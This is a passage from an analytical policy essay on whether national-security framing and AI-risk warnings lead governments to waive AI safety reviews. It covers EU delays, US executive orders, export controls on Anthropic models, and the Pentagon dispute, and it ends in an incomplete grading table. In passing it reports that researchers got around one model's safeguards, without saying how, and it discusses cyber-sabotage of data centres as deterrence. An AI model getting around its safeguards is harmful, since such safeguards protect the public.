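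Europe has postponed far more review through ordinary legislation than Article 46 is likely to suspend. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, so providers of those systems gained sixteen months.

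The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cite late technical standards, late preparations by national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected as the reasons for it. They do not mention a rival or a threat to survival, so this case shows that review can be weakened without securitization.

### Federal agencies as users of AI

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US agencies that use "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them for a specific system, but only after assessing that system's risks and recording the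 reasons in writing.

For example, suppose a disaster agency wants to use a new model to find people trapped by a flood. The officer could waive two months of testing after deciding that the delay would cause more deaths than the model's mistakes. The agency would have to report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary, so researchers can see how often agencies use this power and what reasons they give.

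The memorandum excludes national security systems, where officials are most likely to invoke security. The Biden administration covered those systems in a separate framework in October 2024. That framework also let chief AI officers waive required practices, for example if following them would gravely damage national security. The public would see far less of the reasoning for these waivers than for waivers under the memorandum.

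Both sets of rules apply to the government's own use of AI. A waiver under either would let an agency use a model with less testing, but would not release a company from any duty to the public.

### A security law that required disclosure

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order on AI required companies to report their training plans, safety test results and measures to protect model weights. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It was based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about private industry and direct it for national defence.

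The reporting requirement was weaker than a full safety review because the order set no standard that a model had to meet. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another that called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI and listed national security among its aims. This is the clearest case of a federal requirement disappearing, but Trump needed no emergency power to end it, because any president can revoke a predecessor's executive order. Biden had used a defence law to create the requirement without asking Congress, so Trump did not need to ask Congress to remove it.

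### Permits for data centres

Trump also declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025. He described inadequate energy supply as a threat to the country's prosperity and security, and told agencies to use the emergency procedures in environmental laws. In April the Interior Department announced that it would complete some environmental assessments in about 14 days and the longest kind of study in about 28 days. Such studies often take a year or more. The first project to benefit was a uranium mine in Utah, which the department approved in May.

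A national emergency of this kind lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Senate voted down such a resolution in February 2025.

In July 2025 Trump signed a second order, specifically about data centres. It covers projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and others that officials select, including on national security grounds. Agencies were to look for categories of work to exempt from detailed environmental study, and to open federal land to construction. Most of this relies on ordinary administrative powers.

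These orders are the strongest American evidence that a national security claim can shorten a review, but the review covers buildings and power supply. They do not show that governments waive AI safety tests. They do affect model safety indirectly. If companies can train larger models sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to test them.

### Governors and state law

Several states let the governor suspend laws in an emergency, and some of them have recently adopted AI safety laws. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

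Section 8571 of California's Government Code lets the governor suspend a regulatory statute during a state of emergency if strict compliance would hinder or delay efforts to limit the damage. Section 29-a of New York's Executive Law allows suspensions of up to 30 days, which the governor can renew. Legislators in both states can end the emergency or the suspension by resolution. Texas has a similar law, under which an emergency lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it.

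Governors used these powers heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California suspended environmental review for people rebuilding after the Los Angeles wildfires. No governor is known to have suspended an AI safety law.

If hackers shut down California's hospitals and a company offered a new model that could help repair the damage, the governor could suspend a disclosure duty that would delay the model's release. But the statutes that allow such suspensions require an actual or imminent disaster. A governor who said only that California had to help the United States stay ahead of China would have trouble meeting that condition.

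### The order on voluntary testing

In its main disputes over advanced models in 2026, the federal government used a voluntary programme, an export control letter and a procurement law rather than any of these waivers.

The voluntary programme followed a warning from Anthropic, which announced in April that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Silicon Valley and Washington.

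On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It has officials develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The government would help choose these partners, who would get the model early to repair their own systems.

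The order sets no standard that a model must pass, and developers can refuse to take part. It also expressly states that its testing provisions must not be read as authorising a compulsory licence or permit. Some coverage makes the programme sound stricter. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, for example, refers to a "30-day pause", although the order does not require developers to pause anything.

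Concern about competition weakened the order before Trump signed it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), he withdrew an earlier version amid worries that it could hurt American competitiveness. eWeek reports that the administration then cut the testing period from 90 days to 30, which helped persuade him to sign.

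The order still added review, because it created a route for testing and removed no existing one. The gain over earlier practice was modest. According to CIO Dive, the government had worked with AI companies for years through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and in May CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. The main changes were the NSA's larger role and the secret threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model falls just below it because the model is safe enough or because officials set the threshold too high.

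### Export controls on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that Anthropic had shut off access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known American use of export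 controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It added that the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before launch.

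*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of what followed, reports that several older and weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

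The government thus stopped a release that its own testers had examined, and its decision went through unusually few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but Commerce can send this kind of letter on its own.

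Kessler said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that Commerce makes such assessments at CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards may still leave a risk that officials find unacceptable, but outsiders can't tell without a published assessment.

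The legal basis is also doubtful. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this fits a chatbot poorly because users get answers but never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on a very large number of these answers, a practice called distillation. But the same regulations exclude compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

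Commerce also cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. On 23 June a company sued over the directive. Whatever a court would decide, the letter comes closer to an extraordinary measure than anything the White House did in the autumn, because officials may have gone beyond what the law allows.

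This measure increased scrutiny of the model while bypassing scrutiny of the government. Anthropic later also promised officials earlier access to future models and safeguards, with staff and computing power to help test them. Trump had described the testing programme as voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order.

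A security claim led to more testing, which safety advocates could see as a success. But officials who can stop a release by private letter can also lift the restriction privately, without having to give public reasons for either decision. Representative Gregory Meeks objected at the hearing that letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to all. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and open procedure.

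### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The third dispute was about how the armed forces could use a model they already had. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain.

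According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Hegseth determined on 3 March under a 2018 procurement law that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and that an urgent national security interest required immediate action. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and its contractors could not use them in their work for the department. Hegseth's reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, was that the company might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems.

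Under the 2018 law, the government normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before excluding it. A finding of urgency lets the secretary act first and hear the supplier afterwards. Unlike most of the measures described so far, this one used a security exception to skip a procedural step, but that step protected the supplier and did not test the model's safety.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down a parallel designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her ruling that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. That designation required an adversary who engages in sabotage or subversion, and she found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not one.

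On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. The law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that this reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing a restriction officials dislike.

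The majority also accepted Hegseth's claim that no milder measure would work. The Pentagon could have reviewed its systems one by one to see where Claude's restrictions posed a problem. According to the National Law Review, the judges credited the secretary's decision to make a "clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of such a review. The court therefore approved skipping an assessment partly because it would take time, though the assessment would have concerned military reliability rather than danger to the public.

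Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court on 20 October to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their complaint that Hegseth announced the result four days before his formal determination and found the reasons afterwards. They also feared that companies would hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

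The case was still open in late November. The government had opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), but Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). A think tank allied with Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). This does not show that such warnings caused the designation, which grew out of a contract dispute.

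The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude and removed the company as a supplier when it insisted on them, but it did not waive a safety review of Claude. The effect on safety depends on what replaces Claude. If another company accepts "all lawful uses", the law will be the only restraint on the two uses that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

### A company's promise with a condition

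Companies can also weaken reviews they have promised to carry out. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause development if a model's dangerous capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

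Anthropic still assesses its models and publishes reports on their risks. The change affects what the company does when an assessment goes badly. It had promised to stop, but now its response also depends on where its competitors are. Anthropic decides that for itself, and no law requires it to pause. The condition lasts as long as the race stays close.

There is a reasonable argument for this kind of clause. If one careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones may build the most powerful systems, and the pause will have made nobody safer. Miotti objected to such clauses in 2023. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a similar clause that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

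Such promises are weakest when several companies make them. Suppose three companies are within two months of each other, and each would pause only if it had a six-month lead. None would pause, even if all three found that their latest models were unsafe. An agreement between them could solve this problem, which is one reason Amodei later called for a coordinated pace.

The reasoning behind Anthropic's change is much the same as that of officials who treat a rival state as the main threat. In both cases, an actor accepts that its own technology is dangerous and continues because someone else might get ahead. The change was not a securitization, though, because no government suspended a rule and the competitor in the condition may be another American company.

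### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate that reasoning. Suppose a safety review would cut the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but officials say the delay would raise the chance of losing to a rival by 3 percentage points. Whether they should waive the review depends on how bad losing would be compared with the catastrophe.

| Losing to the rival counts as | Benefit of review | Cost of delay | Better choice |
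|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as the catastrophe | 1 | 3 | Waive |
| One-third as bad | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| One-tenth as bad | 1 | 0.3 | Review |

The expected harm from delay is the 3 points multiplied by the relative weight of losing to the rival, meaning how bad that loss is compared with the catastrophe. The review is worth having if this weight is less than one-third. Two officials can therefore accept the same intelligence and test results but reach opposite decisions. If the catastrophe is human extinction and losing means a decade of Chinese leadership in technology, even a weight of one-tenth may be too high. If losing means conquest, some people would consider it as bad as the catastrophe. An official who calls both outcomes "existential" has chosen a weight without stating it.

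The example assumes that the two dangers are separate, although a victorious rival might also be careless. Suppose the rival's success would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The delay makes that success 3 points more likely, so it adds 0.15 points to the chance of catastrophe (3 per cent of 5). Judged by the chance of catastrophe alone, the review would still be well worth doing. The rival's success would have to raise that chance by about 33 points to cancel the review's whole benefit.

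It also assumes that the rival doesn't react. If the rival responds to the waiver by dropping its own reviews, much of the time gained disappears and both countries' models become more dangerous. Officials also rarely have to choose between a full review and none. If a shorter review kept the whole 1-point benefit and added only half a point to the chance of losing, it would be worth having even if the two losses were counted as equal. The cut from 90 days to 30 in the June order might be defensible for this reason, depending on how much testers can learn in the first month.

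Secrecy matters most for the 3-point figure. Outside researchers can often test a released model and dispute an estimate of its dangers, but a claim about how close a rival is may rest on intercepted messages or satellite images that the government won't release. If the true figure were 0.8 points, review would be the better choice even with the losses counted as equal. Officials could therefore reverse the decision by exaggerating the danger by a factor of about four, and no one outside the government would be able to correct them. Because the June order's test is classified, the other side of the calculation could be hidden too.

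Legislators and voters can still challenge part of the claim without a security clearance, because the weight given to losing is a value judgement. Judges can also compare what officials say with what they do. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon kept seeking to work with Anthropic after calling it a supply chain risk, and considered this inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

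## Whether safety advocacy causes waivers

Officials invoked national security in most of these disputes, but they may not have needed anyone who warns about AI to teach them how. According to the backfire claim, such warnings do contribute: presenting AI as a threat to survival later helps others to justify waiving safety reviews. For this to happen, four things have to follow from one another:

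1. Advocates make AI a matter of survival.
2. Security bodies gain authority over it.
3. Officials redefine the danger as a rival who may get ahead, or as any delay that would let the rival do so.
4. Someone waives a review in the name of survival.

These events could also occur in this order by coincidence, so each link needs evidence of its own.

| Link | Evidence that would separate it from coincidence |
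|---|---|
| Survival | People who hear the advocates come to see AI as a threat to survival, and similar people who don't hear them do not |
| Authority | Officials give a security body new powers and cite the danger to survival as the reason, instead of crime or ordinary contracting |
| Redefinition | The same officials first accept that AI itself is dangerous and later switch to the rival, without having held that view before |
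| Waiver | A named official lifts a named review on grounds of survival, while a similar review survives where nobody made the claim |

Researchers could run a cheap survey experiment to test whether warnings persuade people. They would randomly assign people to read a warning about extinction, a warning about China or no warning, then ask everyone whether the president should be able to skip a safety test. The other links depend on decisions by a few officials, so researchers would need documents and interviews to study them.

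The chain is also less likely than any of its links. If, for illustration, each link had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, all four would happen about 24 per cent of the time. Even if all four happened, advocates would bear little responsibility for a waiver officials would have granted anyway.

### The charge of safety revisionism

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes the most detailed case that warnings about AI lower standards. Khlaaf and West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations use the prospect of an arms race and speculative "existential" risks to justify putting AI into military systems when ordinary safety engineering would reject it.

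The standard of comparison comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of risk. In this tradition, *risk tolerance* is how much risk a society will put up with, and a *risk threshold* is the level above which somebody has to act. Starr thought people count harm in two ways. On an individual scale, each further day of disability counts for more than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. Officials in an autocracy, he thought, would add up the expected harm, which makes the two cases equal.

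According to Khlaaf and West, Starr observed that autocracies and armed forces give too much weight to society as a whole because they want to preserve the regime, whereas democracies consider both society and individuals. In war, a commander who counts only total losses might accept a targeting system that shortens a campaign but puts the people of one village at very high risk. A commander who also considers the risk to each person would be more reluctant.

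Starr also held that experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and let the public's representatives decide whether to accept it. He regarded experts who decide this themselves as a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now make that decision, because no legislature or international body has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable.

They call the companies' method "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering but changing what the words require. A *safety case* was traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Engineers could compare it with a numerical threshold. The strictest of the usual safety integrity levels, for example, allows a protective system to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed. AI developers have proposed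 safety cases to show that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining the catastrophe.

Red-teaming has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity it tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, while in AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Khlaaf and West make a related objection to general tests of a model's capabilities. They note that aviation authorities certify a particular design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. A high score on puzzles is weak evidence that a model will correctly translate an intercepted phone call.

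Their main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that worked out how to evaluate generative AI. They fault it for testing capabilities instead of applying existing military safety procedures. The Pentagon replaced the task force with a unit for rapid experimentation. They also cite a warning from the Navy's chief information officer that commercial models have inherent security weaknesses and are "not recommended for operational use cases".

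Khlaaf and West's most serious examples come from Gaza. Israeli forces used language models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although these models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. An Israeli algorithm used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Khlaaf and West fear that low military standards will spread to policing and energy supply, because military and civilian safety standards influence each other.

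Much of this is convincing as a criticism of testing methods, but the evidence about causes is much weaker. To show that people use the arms race to justify lower standards, Khlaaf and West cite mainly opinion articles and press reports, including a TIME article by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. These sources show that people made such arguments while armed forces were adopting poorly tested AI. They don't identify an official who accepted the argument and then lowered a standard, or compare programmes where officials heard it with programmes where they didn't.

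The Israeli examples count against the claim that safety advocacy causes waivers. Israel was not racing China, and there is no sign that its officers feared extinction by AI, yet on this account they used undertested systems. The pressure of war seems to have been enough. The Pentagon's impatience also predates the current debate, since in 2017 it launched Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video.

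Khlaaf and West also describe another way warnings could do harm. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and West point out that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. In their view, Vance could dismiss safety so easily because AI developers had used the word for speculation about what models might intend.

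This would be a different kind of backfire, because it would occur among officials who reject the advocates' claim. If it were common, we would expect officials who mock AI safety to cut ordinary engineering tests too. The evidence for that is mixed at best. Two months after Vance's speech, the White House told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it.

### How nuclear thresholds came about

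Khlaaf and West present nuclear power as proof that a democracy can set risk thresholds even during an arms race. The history only partly supports them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but left an expert commission to decide what that meant. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), regulators at first did not directly address how safe was safe enough. They had no method for quantifying a reactor's overall risk until 1975.

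Serious work on numerical goals began after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. The commission held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, asked for public comments in 1982, began testing a set of goals in 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986. This public deliberation came three decades after the Act and followed an accident. It also concerned civilian power stations, so it can't show how a democracy sets thresholds for weapons.

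Starr (1981) contributed to that debate with *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which suggested an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people. The abstract gives the design target as 10⁻⁸ and equates this with 0.1 deaths per million, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million, ten times fewer. The NRC repeats the mismatch, as do Khlaaf and West.

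Starr also described the target as about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. Risk analysts of the time often put that risk at around one in a million a year, so he probably meant 10⁻⁸. On either reading, the limit is at least a thousand times the target. He wanted this wide margin because estimates of reactor risk were so uncertain.

By then Starr worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, the American electricity industry's research body. The NRC reports that his proposal relied heavily on the industry's financial interest in safety, since an accident can destroy an expensive plant even if it harms nobody outside. He wanted regulators to require features that protect the public but not the plant, such as a containment building and a remote site, and to check that companies were well managed. Starr, whose work Khlaaf and West use against self-interested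 technologists, was therefore willing to leave much of reactor safety to the industry. His principle about experts may still be right, but the nuclear industry did not follow it as closely as Khlaaf and West imply.

### A safety advocate turns to national security

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is a better test of how a warning about survival can turn into a national security argument. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2019 report focused heavily on China. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

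They argue that AI could upset the balance of power between states, and that AI able to do the work of hackers and virologists could help small groups cause catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* sums up their view by calling superintelligence "inescapably" a matter of national security. Hendrycks gave a more specific reason in an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). If a country lost control of rapidly self-improving AI, every other country would be in danger. If it kept control, it could use the AI against them, for example by building missile defences good enough to make their nuclear deterrents useless. Either way, other states would see a threat to their survival.

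Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning when they propose deterrence through threats of sabotage. In the interview, Hendrycks suggested that a state could cut a data centre's power with a cyberattack instead of bombing it. He wanted governments to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would do less harm to civilians. Such sabotage is an extraordinary measure, but it does not involve waiving safety reviews.

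They reject a voluntary moratorium because they expect competitors to continue. They also reject a new Manhattan Project. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a state could not hide such a project, since the data centre would be visible to satellites and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished. Rivals would treat it as a serious escalation. Security clearances could also drive away much of the workforce the project would need. They thus treat the threat from China as a reason for restraint, whereas Aschenbrenner treated it as a reason to speed up.

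Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that rivalry can lead to recklessness. They recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than red", and expect officials in a close race to tolerate a higher risk of losing control of AI because defeat seems worse. They want the government to make developers test their models, but not to require a licence. Hendrycks thought that testing for malicious use before a release would take about a week, and that people exaggerated the conflict between safety and competitiveness. He added that this could change once AI agents act on people's behalf and companies become liable for the damage. If a week is enough, it is hard to believe that testing would make a country lose its lead.

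The case shows that a prominent safety advocate can go from framing AI risk as a matter of human extinction to framing it as one of national security within two years. It also suggests that a rivalry others had created partly shaped Hendrycks's advocacy. He had earlier told TIME that "competitive pressures are the largest risk factor". He published in March 2025 partly because China had nearly caught up with the United States, which made a plan based on a large American lead less realistic.

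His allies then promoted the paper in language that suits a race. CAIS AF, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, described it as "a call to action" and said policymakers should follow it "to ensure U.S. leadership". An official could easily adopt the goal of leadership and ignore the tests and the warnings against a race. That is a real risk of arguing this way, but the paper caused neither Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting duty nor Vance's speech in Paris, because it appeared after both.

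### Explanations that need no advocates

Competition with China shaped American AI policy well before the risk of extinction from AI became a mainstream subject. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy cited Chinese and Russian military investment in AI, and in February 2019 Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in the field. Advocates had already begun to warn about superintelligence (Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014), so the dates don't rule out their influence. But China's plan gave American officials sufficient reason to worry about China even without those warnings.

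AI companies also have commercial reasons to oppose review, and security is a useful argument for them. In an August 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047, OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and cited American competitiveness and national security as reasons to leave such rules to the federal government. People can make the national security argument without accepting that AI threatens human extinction. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI will kill everyone and called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk.

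Trump, the most important official, has likewise said that he has no concerns about extinction, and he still opposes slowing down. Defenders of the backfire claim could answer that officials took from the advocates only the belief that AI will be immensely powerful. But companies tell investors the same thing every week, so researchers would have to show that an official's belief came from the advocates.

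The three explanations for the waivers predict different patterns. If rivalry with China drives them, they should follow news of Chinese progress. If companies' commercial interests drive them, officials should loosen rules about discrimination and consumer protection as readily as rules about catastrophe, because complying with either costs companies money. If warnings about survival drive them, officials should mostly waive reviews meant to prevent catastrophe, and should do so after accepting the warnings.

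Commercial pressure and a general dislike of regulation are the explanations that best fit what governments have done so far. Trump revoked all of Biden's executive order on AI, including its sections on civil rights and consumer protection. The European Union postponed requirements for systems that sort job applicants, which few people consider a threat to human survival.

### The state laws

Warnings about catastrophe have also led to new safety requirements. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois adopted its own law in 2026. All three legislatures passed these laws by ordinary votes, after the usual lobbying and amendments.

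SB 53 is an example of riskification. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below extinction, and a court can apply it. Companies must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death. The law gave an emergency agency authority over AI without suspending any rules.

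Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains an emergency exemption, so a governor who wanted to suspend one of them would have to use the state's general disaster law. Illinois gives its governor less power to suspend laws than California does. The Illinois disaster statute applies to laws that prescribe procedures for state business and to the rules of state agencies, so it may not cover a duty the legislature has imposed on a private company.

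SB 53 makes two concessions to security. Companies can remove information from published documents to protect national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The Pentagon could therefore override one of the law's requirements by signing a contract that conflicts with it, without declaring an emergency or persuading anyone that survival is at stake.

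Opponents of such laws have cited competition with China. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws argued, among other things, that a patchwork of rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. The order couldn't repeal state AI laws, but it told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It is the closest the federal government has come to attacking safety rules in the name of national rivalry.

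Without safety advocates, there might have been no reporting duty for Trump to revoke in 2025 and no SB 53 for the Justice Department to challenge. Anyone who counts only the reviews that governments lift will therefore blame advocates for losing protections they helped to create. It is fairer to compare the reviews in force today with those that would exist if nobody had warned of catastrophe. That comparison probably favours the advocates so far, though nobody can observe the alternative.

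### Privacy after September 2001

Some writers on AI policy fear a repeat of what happened to internet privacy. In May 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission voted three to two to ask Congress for an online privacy law. In October 2001, less than a month after the September 11 attacks, its new chairman, Timothy Muris, announced that the commission would enforce existing laws instead. Later that month Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government wider access to communications records. The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. On this account, alarm about terrorism blocked regulation and helped companies such as Google build their business on personal data.

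The timing suggests the attacks mattered, but they were not the only change. Muris had taken office in June 2001 under a new president who was less keen on regulation, and two of the five commissioners had already opposed the request in 2000. Congress was still considering the subject after the attacks, and a Senate committee approved an online privacy bill in May 2002. Google had started selling advertisements linked to searches in 2000, when investors were pressing internet companies to earn money.

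European governments also feared terrorism, but the European Union adopted new rules on privacy in electronic communications in 2002 and kept its general data protection law. In 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London, it required telephone and internet companies to store records for the police. The fear of terrorism thus weakened Europeans' privacy from the state much more than their privacy from companies. In the United States, that fear probably drew attention away from the effort to regulate companies, but it is uncertain whether it ended the effort.

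The case suggests that a security alarm can prevent an AI rule from being adopted at all. There would then be no waiver to sign, so a researcher who counts waivers would miss the loss. But the people who raised the alarm about terrorism were not the people who wanted privacy laws, so the case can't show that advocates of regulation cause its defeat by warning about threats to survival.

### Climate emergencies

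Climate activists are a closer match, because they used the language of survival themselves. One of the best-known groups called itself Extinction Rebellion. The British House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, and the European Parliament did the same in November. Hundreds of local councils also declared one. Vuori notes that such declarations give officials no new powers. When the British government set a stricter emissions target in June 2019, it amended an existing law in the ordinary way.

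Governments did set some rules aside for clean energy in 2022. In June President Biden declared an emergency over the electricity supply and suspended certain new import duties on solar panels from four Asian countries for two years. In December the European Union adopted a temporary regulation that let member states skip some environmental assessments for wind and solar projects in areas they had already assessed more generally. Governments thus weakened a review that served one environmental goal in order to pursue another, much as we would expect if the backfire claim were true.

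The immediate cause in Europe, however, was the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Within months, the gas shortage produced a measure that three years of climate declarations had not. The measure gave many climate activists part of what they wanted, which was faster permits for wind and solar power. If AI follows this pattern, a shock such as a ruinous cyberattack or a Chinese breakthrough would matter more than warnings. The warnings might still affect what officials do after the shock, because officials in a hurry often use proposals that already exist. Hendrycks had this in mind when he told Frazier and colleagues that he wanted there to be "at least something lying around".

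### Grading the links

| Link | Grade | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates make AI a matter of survival | Shown as an attempt; plausible as persuasion | The 2023 statement, and polls in which many voters fear extinction | Proof that advocates, and not films, news or personal experience, persuaded the voters |
| Security bodies gain authority | Plausible | Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview came shortly before an order that gave the NSA a role in testing | A link to survival, since the alarm was about cyberattacks |
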